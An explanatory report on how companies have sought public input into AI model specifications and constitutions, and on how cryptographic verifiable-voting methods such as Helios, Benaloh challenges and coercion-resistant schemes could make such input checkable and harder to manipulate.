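# Making Public Input into AI Values Verifiable and Resistant to Manipulation

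## How the public has been asked to shape AI models' values

Companies that build AI models decide how those models behave, including which requests a chatbot refuses, how it handles a question about immigration, and whether it gives an opinion when asked. The largest developers now set out many of these decisions in public documents. Since 2023, some of them have also used online votes, surveys and discussions to ask members of the public what the documents should contain. A public input process is any such exercise whose results are supposed to inform one of these documents. The organiser is the body that runs the process and handles the results, and is often the AI company itself.

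Elections face a related problem, since outsiders, voters and the officials who count the votes can all try to alter the outcome. Cryptographers have worked for decades on methods that let anyone check a count without trusting the officials, while keeping each person's vote secret. A public input process involves much more than a vote, so whether these methods can protect it depends on what else it includes.

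### What a model specification does

A model specification is a written statement, used in training, of how an AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's post accompanying the current version, describes the document as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, one that all other training and instructions should agree with.

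Claude models use the constitution to write conversations in which it might be relevant, produce answers in line with its values, and rank possible answers. Future versions of Claude then train on this material. The constitution therefore shapes the model through examples rather than as a set of rules that software looks up, and the effect of any sentence in it depends on how that sentence is interpreted in the examples.

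OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface rather than an implementation, meaning that it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but not the details of how training produces it. The behaviour it describes is usually up to three months ahead of what the models do at the time of writing. Users and outside developers cannot override the Spec's hard rules, which mostly forbid things such as helping with a bomb, but they can override its defaults, which cover matters like tone and format.

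Both companies acknowledge that their models depart from the documents. OpenAI says this happens because training can lag behind a change in the text, can teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation that users create. Influencing the specification therefore changes what the developer aims for, and only indirectly what the model does.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's staff wrote the company's first constitution, and Anthropic conceded that this gave its developers an "outsized role" in selecting its models' values. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to draw up a constitution from public input instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that the resulting model was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned (trained further after its general training)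 on principles collected from the public.

The survey company PureSpectrum helped the team recruit 1,002 US adults, selected to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race because it relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tools. It also limited the sample to people already somewhat familiar with generative AI, meaning they had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

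These people took part through a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform best known for its use in Taiwan, where the government consulted citizens in 2015 on how to regulate Uber. Polis participants see short statements by other people and answer each with agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements, but they cannot reply to one another, so they can only persuade each other through the statements. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, marks the groups that emerge, and shows which statements have support in all of them. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for large-scale discussion, puts participation in the Taiwanese consultations at more than 200,000 people over dozens of issues.

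Huang and colleagues made one change, requiring participants to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, 2023), and the instructions explained that the answers would become rules for training. The team opened the vote with 21 examples to show what a usable statement looked like, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without examples, people had often been confused and proposed things outside the scope.

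Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The published average is 34 votes per person, but the published totals give 38. After moderation, 275 statements remained, so a typical participant voted on only a small part of them. The team then kept the statements with the most agreement across the two opinion groups Polis had found, merged duplicates, and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". It stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because it expected its training methods to work best on a document of similar length and density. The finished public constitution had 75 principles.

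The team used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a model generates pairs of answers to a prompt and judges which answer better fits a principle from the constitution. Those judgements then guide further training. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, using the same data, settings and random seed, so that differences between the two models should come from the principles alone.

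The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while the company's version more often described what a model should avoid.

The models differed less than their constitutions did. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters comparing the models in conversation found them about equally helpful and rated the standard model as more harmless, though that difference was only just statistically significant. The models differed more clearly on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The public model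 showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

However, on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the public model resembled every political group less than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, and a model that declines to take sides does not answer surveys as people do. Matching the public's views and following the public's instructions are different goals, and the people running a process have to choose which one to measure.

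None of these tests shows directly whether the public model obeyed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no measure of that and list it as future work. They also trained only one model on each document, so it is unclear how much of the difference a second training run would reproduce. They were unusually open with their material, releasing the anonymised statements and votes and the code notebook they used to build the constitution. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the calculation, though they cannot establish who cast the votes, because the team recorded participants only under random identifiers to protect their privacy.

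### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people while revising an earlier version of its Model Spec, then published a more developed study, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, judged examples of model behaviour rather than voting on rules. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

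OpenAI selected prompts on which it expected people to disagree about the ideal response. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. The researchers had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions on how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, scored criteria that the researchers had written, and added criteria of their own.

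OpenAI tested whether people agreed with its Model Spec without requiring them to read the long document. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared the model's rankings with the participants'. GPT-5 Thinking's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

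The 80% figure measures agreement between participants and one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves much open and that another model might read it differently. The company also notes that this model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation. That could well have raised the figure, since a model that has learned what people tend to like will often rank answers as people do, whatever the Spec requires. The figure also depends on the choice of prompts, and a set with more questions about sex and politics would presumably have lowered it.

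OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as the importance of a hint of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the second method will not scale to much larger numbers of participants.

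OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and setting aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It had said it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study. Like Huang and colleagues, it released its data, which it posted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

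The two processes gave people different kinds of influence. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed rules and voted on them, and Anthropic used those rules to train a research model. In the OpenAI study, participants only reacted to examples and the company inferred rules from their reactions, but it planned to add the changes it accepted to the document that guides its products.

### How things stand in 2026

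Anthropic wrote the current constitution for Claude, which dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists company staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, counted fifteen of these reviewers, including two Catholic clergy. Anthropic says it will probably keep seeking comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, but it mentions no public vote.

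Anthropic has since widened its consultations. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution, among other things. Anthropic invites the participants, does not tally their views, and has not committed to acting on them.

Anthropic has also surveyed the public on a much larger scale than in its 2023 experiment. In November and December 2025, YouGov polled 51,993 people in the United States for the company about their hopes, fears, work and regulation (Anthropic, 2026). The poll did not cover what the constitution should contain, and Anthropic does not say that the answers will change it. The results do bear on who should run a public input process, because only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make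 decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts.

Public feedback is one of several regular inputs to OpenAI's Model Spec, along with problems staff find in testing, changes in company policy, and new products. The company says this feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. Any employee can propose an amendment, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. As far as the public record shows, no leading developer has committed to following the outcome of a public vote.

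Critics disagree about how much this matters and how to fix it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that a constitution as thorough as Anthropic's appears to settle questions that ought to stay open for legislatures and democratic publics, and that it leaves Anthropic to decide them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, makes a much more modest proposal that gives the public no role. He asks Anthropic to promise that it will at least consult the document's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and will say so publicly if it overrides either.

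Voters may want a say in how AI develops. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of the technology. The poll came from an interested party, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which suggests that an open invitation to take part would mainly attract people with strong views.

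### Six stages between an opinion and a model

Huang and colleagues divide their method into selecting participants, eliciting input, transforming it, and training and evaluating a model. For questions of security, it is more useful to divide the process slightly differently, by the points at which different people could interfere.

| Stage | What happens | What interference could alter |
|---|---|---|
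| Recruiting | The organiser defines a public and finds people from it | Whose views count as the public's |
| Choosing questions | The organiser picks the topic, prompts, examples or opening statements | Which disagreements can come to light |
| Collecting answers | Participants vote, rank, comment or discuss | What individual answers contain, and how many real people stand behind them |
| Combining answers | An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many answers into one result, produces a list or a ranking | Which answers prevail |
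| Writing the specification | Staff turn the result into the text of a document | What the result means, and which parts of it survive |
| Training the model | The developer uses the document to produce training material | Whether behaviour changes as the text requires |

Election security can concentrate on how votes are collected and combined because the law settles most of the rest: who may vote, who may stand, and what follows when a candidate wins. A public input process has no such framework. In the OpenAI study, the company chose the prompts, and therefore the subjects the public could complain about. In Collective Constitutional AI, the research team decided on the seed statements, the moderation and the limit of 95 ideas, and it published these decisions and explained its reasons.

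The stages also depend on one another in order, so protecting one does little good if those around it are unprotected. Even a perfect count of the answers cannot correct a skewed sample of people, and neither a good sample nor an accurate count has any effect if the staff who write the specification leave the result out.

### Who might manipulate a process, and what they would want

In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Frazier (2026) calls documents that encode AI models' values the "highest-leverage point" of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A single document can shape a model's answers to a very large number of users. Konya and colleagues argue more generally that any system that uses public opinion to direct large resources gives people a strong incentive to tamper with the opinion it receives.

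They distinguish two forms of tampering. Disruptive manipulation is meant to damage the legitimacy of the result. Hateful contributions can wreck a discussion, automated accounts can add so much noise that the votes become useless, and an attack on the servers can take the platform offline. Biasing manipulation is meant to move the result towards a chosen target while the process still looks legitimate. A group of people or bots may coordinate their votes or write statements designed to mislead other voters, or someone may break into the stored data and change it. Disruption is usually easy to notice, but biasing works only while it goes unnoticed, so a lack of visible trouble is weak evidence that a result is sound.

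Outsiders are people with no right to take part. A government or political campaign might want a model to treat its cause more favorably, which requires a biased result that others believe. It would have the most to gain on subjects where OpenAI found that people disagreed with the Model Spec, especially political content. A competitor of the developer, or a group that opposes the company, might be satisfied with making the result unusable. Either aim looks feasible because past processes were small. In Collective Constitutional AI, the 275 surviving statements received at most about 140 votes each on average, so a few dozen coordinated votes could have decided whether a statement near the threshold passed.

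Participants are real people whom the organiser has admitted, but some may care only about a fee. Konya and colleagues observe that payment raises participation but does not necessarily make people more honest or thoughtful. Enough careless answers can disrupt the process as much as a deliberate attack. Other participants may want a strongly held view to count more than once, or may be willing to answer as someone else directs, for money or under pressure. Coordination among participants is the hardest of these to judge. Konya and colleagues treat people who collude to bias a result as bad actors, yet parties and campaign groups also agree on a position and vote for it together in ordinary elections. The difference is whether people vote for what they think, and an organiser cannot tell that from the votes alone.

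The organiser of a public consultation has both a reason to skew the result and the opportunity to do so. A developer may hope that the public will endorse what it already does, or at least not demand changes that are expensive or awkward for its products. It may also want credit for consulting people while keeping its freedom to decide. Konya and colleagues warn that decision-makers who judge for themselves how well an action matches public opinion can easily bend the outcome towards their own interests. Organisers can also skew the result without acting in bad faith. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices in selecting, merging and rewording statements could have affected how faithfully the principles represent the public's preferences.

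An organiser usually has little reason to disrupt its own process, although one that disliked the emerging result might welcome a disruption as grounds for discarding it. Biasing the result is far easier, because the organiser already holds the answers and counts them, so it does not need false accounts or stolen passwords. Participants who receive only the final list of principles cannot tell whether the count was altered.

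## Checking that every vote was counted

People who vote on paper can check that the box starts empty, watch the ballots go in and stay for the count. Online voters can't watch any of this. They press a button, and the organiser later announces a result. An online vote is verifiable if people can check the result from published evidence, without trusting the organiser or its software.

### What voters and observers check

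Researchers usually divide the path from a voter's choice to the result into three steps, which *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) sets out. A vote is cast as intended if the ballot that leaves the voter's device contains the choice the voter made. It is recorded as cast if that ballot reaches the public record unchanged. It is counted as recorded if the announced result is the correct total of all the ballots in the record. A system is end-to-end verifiable if people can check all three steps.

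Different people can check different links, because only the voter knows what they meant to choose, while anyone with a computer can add up a public record. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, therefore match the links to two older terms. Individual verifiability means that voters can check their own votes, which covers the first two links. Universal verifiability means that any observer can check the count, which covers the last.

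Neither term covers votes that should not be there. If an organiser adds 50 invented ballots, every real voter still finds their own ballot in the record, and the record still adds up. Eligibility verifiability covers such votes by letting any observer check that each vote came from a person entitled to cast it, and that nobody has more than one vote in the count.

A system can appear to meet such a list of requirements and still produce a false result. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) gives two examples. One voter's encrypted ballot might contain an illegal number of votes, such as minus five for a rival. Or tampered devices might give the same receipt to two people who voted alike, so that both find the same ballot in the record and think it is their own, while someone replaces the other ballot. In both cases individual voters are satisfied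 and the count is correct for the ballots in the record, but the result is wrong.

Küsters and Müller prefer a definition that covers the election as a whole and allows for imperfect checking. An election system meets it, for given values of k and δ, if the probability that observers accept a result that is wrong by more than k honest votes, or that counts a dishonest voter more than once, is at most δ, whatever the attacker does. For example, if three honest voters choose A, two dishonest voters also take part, and the announced result is two votes each for A and B, then one honest vote is missing. That result is acceptable for k = 1 but not for k = 0. Ideally both parameters would be zero, but that is rarely possible because some voters never check.

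### Accountability, software independence and transparency

If a voter complains that their ballot is missing from the record, the server may have dropped it, the voter may have forgotten to send it, or the voter may be lying. Verifiability only requires that someone can notice a wrong result, while accountability also requires evidence that identifies at least one party who misbehaved. Küsters and Müller consider verifiability without accountability too weak for practical use, because nobody faces consequences if a check shows only that either a voter, the server or all the officials cheated.

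Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. He argues that nobody can realistically prove a large program free of errors, and advises, "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Scanned paper ballots meet this standard because a hand count can expose a faulty scanner. They also meet Rivest's stronger version, in which officials can correct the error without holding the election again.

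End-to-end verifiability implies software independence, but the reverse is not true. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, show this with an imaginary election in which a scanner counts paper ballots and one trusted official privately counts them again. If the two totals differ, the official raises the alarm. Faulty software cannot change the result unnoticed, so the system is software-independent. However, the official can announce any result, and voters have no way to find out. Similarly, if an AI company hired an auditor to inspect its survey results in private, the auditor could catch software errors, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

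Jamroga and colleagues also distinguish a verifiable system from a verified election. A system may allow every check, but an election run on it is not verified if nobody carries out any checks.

Transparency is looser than any of these properties, and usually means that the organiser publishes its code, its data or an account of what it did. Published code does not prove that a count was honest because, as Adida points out in *Helios*, voters cannot tell which software is actually running on a server. Published data show only which answers the organiser says it received. Verifiability also requires a link between the published data and what individual voters did.

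### How a Helios election works

Helios is a free, web-based voting system that Ben Adida released in 2008 for clubs, student governments and online communities, where people want a secret ballot but have little reason to fear coercion. In March 2009 the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium elected its president with a revised version. About 5,000 of its 25,000 eligible students and staff registered, and nearly 4,000 voted in each of two rounds. *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*, by Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, describes how the system worked.

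Before voting opens, a group of trustees creates the key for the election. Each trustee chooses a secret number and publishes a second number calculated from it. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the published number. Multiplying the published numbers together gives the election's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a vote. The matching secret key is the sum of the trustees' secrets, and nobody ever calculates it. Each trustee must also prove that they know their own secret. Otherwise, the last trustee to publish could choose a number that cancels out the others and gives that trustee sole control of the key.

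In this arrangement all the trustees must take part in decryption, so one lost secret can stop the count. Other systems use a threshold, such as any three trustees out of five. That makes creating the key more complicated, because trustees have to exchange pieces of their secrets through private channels. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira worry more about the trustees themselves, who usually run identical software from one supplier and press the buttons they are told to press. At Louvain, experts took the hard disks out of several laptops, switched off the wireless cards, generated the keys and then destroyed the system discs. Even so, the trustees had to rely heavily on the election commission.

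In Helios, the trustees can read individual votes if they all conspire. They still cannot falsify the count without leaving evidence, because anyone can repeat the checks on it at any time.

To vote, a person opens a web page that loads the whole ballot and then doesn't use the network again until it has encrypted the voter's choices. The page then displays a short fingerprint of the encrypted ballot, and the voter chooses whether to cast the ballot or test it.

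The test, called the Benaloh challenge after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, checks whether the page encrypted the choice the voter made. If the voter asks for a test, the page reveals the random number it used in the encryption. The voter can then repeat the encryption with independent software and see whether it produces the same fingerprint. For the Louvain election, Harvard and the École normale supérieure de Cachan in France each hosted such a program. The voter cannot cast a tested ballot and has to make a new one.

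The test works because the page displays the fingerprint before the voter chooses whether to cast or test the ballot, and by then the page can't change the ballot undetected. Helios also asks voters to log in only when they cast a ballot, so a corrupted page is less likely to identify the people who are unlikely to test it. People who can't vote can also make and test ballots, so a campaign group could run hundreds of tests without casting a vote.

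Once the voter logs in and casts the ballot, Helios posts it on a bulletin board, a public record of encrypted ballots and proofs. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, list four properties such a board needs: anyone can read it, nobody can remove or alter an entry, everyone sees the same contents, and it stays available until the checking is over. If different people could see different versions, each voter might find their own ballot on a version that no auditor had counted.

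Louvain set aside a full day after voting for people to check the board, and about 30% of voters did. The university had given voters digitally signed documents at registration and again before the check, so that anyone with a genuine complaint could prove it. Seven people complained over the two rounds. Some had missed the vote and were trying to cast one late, some were curious about the system, and others had mixed up their receipts. Adida and colleagues found that the evidence made complaints easier to settle, despite the objection they had heard that verifiable elections would attract endless complaints.

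Each encrypted ballot also carries proof that it is valid. Helios gives every possible answer its own encrypted number, which should be 1 if the voter chose that answer and 0 if not. Since nobody can read the encrypted numbers, a dishonest voter could try to encrypt 100 instead. To prevent this, the voter's browser attaches zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. One proof shows that each number is either 0 or 1, and another shows that the voter has chosen no more answers than the rules allow.

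Keeler and Smyth explain the idea with two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend. The friend holds the balls behind their back, may or may not swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours is right every time. Someone who is guessing has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

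### Adding encrypted votes

Helios combines the encrypted votes into an encrypted total, and the trustees decrypt only that total, never an individual ballot. This works because Helios uses a form of ElGamal encryption in which multiplying encrypted votes produces an encryption of their sum.

In a small example, three people vote yes, no and yes. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. The base number is g = 2 and the secret key is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the voter's browser picks a random number r and calculates the pair 2^r and 2^v × 8^r.

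| | Vote | Random number | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Ballot 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Ballot 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| All three multiplied | 2 | 12 | 2 | 9 |

The two encrypted yes votes look different because each used a different random number. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the product of the three ballots, (2, 9), is an encryption of 1 + 0 + 1. Anyone can multiply the ballots on the bulletin board without a key.

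Decrypting the product means raising its first number to the power of the secret key, which gives 2³ = 8, and dividing its second number, 9, by the result. Since 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3. The answer is 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4. Because 4 = 2², there were two yes votes.

Two trustees could share this key by holding the secrets 1 and 2. One would calculate 2¹ = 2 and the other 2² = 4. Multiplying these gives the 8 needed for decryption, and neither trustee learns the other's secret.

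With such small numbers, anyone could find the key by trial and error. The powers of 2 also start repeating after eleven steps, so the example could not count more than ten votes. The Louvain election replaced 23 with a prime that is 2,048 binary digits long.

The trustees must also prove that they decrypted the total correctly. Helios uses a method by David Chaum and Torben Pedersen for this. Let x be a trustee's secret, y = g^x the number that trustee published at the start, and a the first number of the combined ballot. The trustee announces d = a^x as their part of the decryption and must show that they used the same x to compute y and d. They pick a new random number w and publish A = g^w and B = a^w. They then receive a random challenge c and reply with t = w + cx. Anyone can check that g^t = A × y^c and that a^t = B × d^c.

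Both equations hold for an honest trustee. A trustee who used a different exponent for d could satisfy both for at most one value of c, and had to fix A and B before knowing c. The reply does not reveal x, because the unknown w hides it. In practice, the trustee's software calculates the challenge c by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to the numbers already published, so no examiner has to be present. Auditors can repeat that calculation years later.

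At Louvain, an independent company wrote its own program to check the ballots, the proofs and the total. In the first round the leading candidate received 555.44 of 1,111 weighted votes, just short of a majority. Adida and colleagues report that the company's audit helped people accept this result quickly and avoided a recount.

### Shuffling ballots before opening them

The original version of Helios used a different method, called a mix network. Each server in a series takes the whole list of encrypted ballots, shuffles it, and re-encrypts each ballot so that it looks different. The trustees then decrypt the shuffled ballots one at a time. Observers can read every vote, but they cannot trace any vote to a voter as long as at least one server keeps its ordering secret.

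Multiplying a ballot by an encryption of zero changes the ballot's appearance. In the example above, an encryption of zero with the random number 2 is (4, 18). Multiplying ballot 1, which is (16, 4), by this gives (18, 3), which still decrypts to a yes vote.

A server could swap in ballots chosen by its operator during the shuffle, so it has to publish a proof that it did not. In Adida's original design, the server shuffles the same ballots another 80 times. For each extra shuffle, a challenge determines whether the server must reveal how it made that shuffle or how that shuffle differs from the real one. If the real shuffle is false, the server can reveal at most one of the two correctly. To pass, it would have to guess all 80 challenges in advance, a chance of about one in 10²⁴. In 2008, producing this proof for 500 voters took three hours on a small rented server.

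Adding encrypted votes reveals less than shuffling them, because nobody sees an individual ballot, but it works only when the result is a sum. Shuffling allows any counting method, including those that eliminate candidates and transfer votes. In a public input process, addition would suit agree and disagree votes on a fixed list of statements. The rankings that OpenAI collected could require shuffling, depending on how the organiser meant to combine them.

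Publishing even a total can reveal more than the organiser intended. Louvain gave different weights to the votes of professors, researchers, staff and students, and its rules forbade publishing each group's results. Adida and colleagues realised that, with the exact weights, anyone could work out those results from the final total. They used slightly rounded weights instead, which left around 100,000 possible breakdowns by group for each candidate.

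The bulletin board also creates a longer-term risk to secrecy, because anyone can keep a copy of it. Keeler and Smyth note that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ElGamal, and anyone with a saved copy could then read the ballots. Louvain limited the damage by listing voters under aliases, but outsiders could then no longer check that every ballot belonged to a real voter and had to rely on the election commission for that check.

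### How many people need to check

Mathematics guarantees the count, but the first two links depend on voters checking. If each voter checks independently with probability p, and someone has altered m votes, the probability that at least one affected voter notices is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Küsters and Müller give the equivalent formula for sElect, a voting system they both worked on.

| Share of voters who check | 5 altered votes | 20 altered votes | 300 altered votes |
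|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a given rate of checking, the chance of detecting altered votes depends on how many were altered, regardless of the size of the electorate. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, concluded that testing 1% of ballots is plenty in an election with 100 million votes, because changing the outcome would normally require altering far more than a few hundred. He acknowledged that a few hundred votes can matter in a small election. In a panel of 1,000 people, 20 altered votes are 2% of the total, and if 1% of the panel check, there is an 82% chance that all 20 go unnoticed. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, about 14% of the panel would have to check.

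These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the attacker cannot tell who will check. *Verifiable Postal Voting* (2016) identifies this as a key assumption behind Helios. The assumption is reasonable when an association of cryptographers holds an election, but less so for ordinary voters, because a corrupted device could recognise some of them as unlikely to check. If an attacker altered only those voters' votes, p would be much smaller than the average.

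Someone who notices a change may also be unable to prove it. At Louvain all seven complaints turned out to be harmless, and an organiser who receives one complaint from 1,000 people will be tempted to assume that it is harmless too. The formula gives the chance that somebody notices a problem, but whether they can prove it to others depends on the system's accountability.

### What a published survey would gain

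Outsiders can already add up the published votes from Collective Constitutional AI, so the last step, checking that votes were counted as recorded, needs no cryptography. Plain data are more useful than an encrypted total because researchers can also try other ways of combining the answers.

A survey like this would gain most from strengthening the middle link. Its participants cannot tell which row of the published data is theirs, so they cannot check whether anyone changed or deleted it. They could check without a full Helios election by using the method in sElect, where each voter keeps a random code and later looks for it beside their vote in the published results. Küsters and Müller report that this check makes altering even a few votes very risky for an attacker. If participants also received signed receipts, they could prove that their answers were missing. However, a voter who can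 find their own vote may also be able to show it to a vote buyer.

An encrypted bulletin board would hide the answers from the organiser until it had published every ballot, which a code beside each answer does not do. The organiser of an ordinary survey reads the answers as they arrive, so it can see which ones are inconvenient before deciding what to release. With an encrypted board, it could still refuse to accept ballots, but it would not know what they contained. This protection requires trustees who are independent of the organiser, because if they all work for the AI company, they can decrypt the ballots early.

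The first link would be harder to secure. A Benaloh challenge could show whether the survey page records the answers people choose, but it works best when the page cannot identify the person using it. Survey companies that pay participants often send each one a personal URL, which identifies them from the start.

Participants would also have little reason to check. Louvain's voters were choosing the head of their own university, and the losing candidate had a strong reason to look for mistakes. A survey about chatbots has no losing candidate, and people who took part for a small fee may never return to the site. Ali and Murray report that very few voters verify their votes, even in trials of real voting systems. If 1% of a panel of 1,000 checked, that would be ten people.

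Small alterations could still matter. If a statement has about 140 votes, as in Collective Constitutional AI, changing 20 of them from disagree to agree would raise its support by 14 percentage points. If 1% of participants checked their votes, the chance of discovering the change would again be 18%.

Outsiders would still have to trust the recruitment company on voters' eligibility. The organiser could publish a list of aliases and show that each had voted once, but this would not prove that each alias belonged to a different real person.

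Full ballot secrecy would also make the published data less useful. Adida's original Helios shuffles the answers to each question separately, because a person's full set of answers to a long ballot may be unique and could identify them. Polis needs those full sets to find opinion groups. If the organiser released only a verified total for each statement, nobody could check which groups had agreed on it.

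## Votes that cannot be proved to a buyer or a coercer

If survey participants receive a code for finding their own answers in the published data, anyone who is paying for those answers or has threatened them will ask to see the code. Verifiable voting systems therefore try to give voters evidence that convinces them but no one else.

### Spying, selling and following orders

Ballot secrecy means that nobody learns more about how a person voted than the result reveals. It protects voters against spying, for example by an employer who records encrypted ballots as they cross the office network. Keeler and Smyth trace its modern form to the Australian colonies, which introduced identical ballot papers in 1856. Until then, each party could print its own ballots, and onlookers could tell how a person was voting from the paper's size and style.

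Protecting votes from spies does not stop vote selling, because a seller will willingly show the buyer everything they have. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* that all earlier verifiable protocols for secret ballots gave voters a receipt they could show. A voting booth gives no receipt, so a seller can take the money and vote as they please, and the buyer has only their word for it. Receipt-freeness is the property that a voter cannot prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to. It is easy to get wrong, and Hirt and Sako later showed in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own protocol did not have it.

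A coercer may not need a receipt. A violent partner can sit beside the voter, or demand the password and cast the vote themselves. A voting system has the stronger property of coercion resistance if a voter can disobey a coercer who gives orders during voting, without the coercer being able to tell. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson described this property in a 2005 paper and presented a voting system designed to provide it. The voter still needs to be alone at some point, because no system can help someone who is watched from registration until the polls close.

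Stéphanie Delaune, Steve Kremer and Mark Ryan define coercion resistance by comparing two cases. In one, a voter does everything the coercer says; in the other, the voter only pretends to obey and secretly votes as they like. The system is coercion-resistant if there is some way of pretending that the coercer cannot tell from real obedience. Their definition has another voter's choice differ between the cases to keep the totals the same, so the coercer cannot detect the pretence from the totals.

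In a real election, the totals give the coercer a clue about whether a voter obeyed. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a definition by Küsters and colleagues that allows for this. The definition requires that voters who try to evade the coercer almost always succeed, and that the coercer's ability to tell evasion from obedience stays below a number δ.

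For example, suppose a coercer orders someone to agree with a statement, and 139 other people also vote on it, which is about the average number of votes per statement in Collective Constitutional AI. Each of the others is as likely to agree as to disagree. If the coercer punishes the voter whenever fewer than 70 people agree, the voter has a 50% chance of punishment after disobeying and about a 43% chance after obeying. No system that publishes this total can bring δ below that difference of seven percentage points. With only two other voters, the difference would be 50 points, so small groups are much harder to protect.

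### Orders to stay away or vote at random

A coercer who expects people to vote the wrong way can order them not to vote, which is called forced abstention. Verifiable systems can make this easy to enforce, because the bulletin board often shows who has voted. Aliases like those at Louvain give little protection, since the coercer can demand to know the alias. Finogina, Herranz and Rønne note in *Expanding the Toolbox* that nothing can prevent forced abstention if the coercer can see the ballot a voter submits.

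A coercer can also order people to vote at random. Some paper systems print the candidates in a different order on each ballot and let voters take home a strip that shows which position they marked but not the names. The strip hides whom they voted for, but a coercer can tell voters to mark the top position and then check the strip to confirm that they did, which spreads their votes evenly over the candidates.

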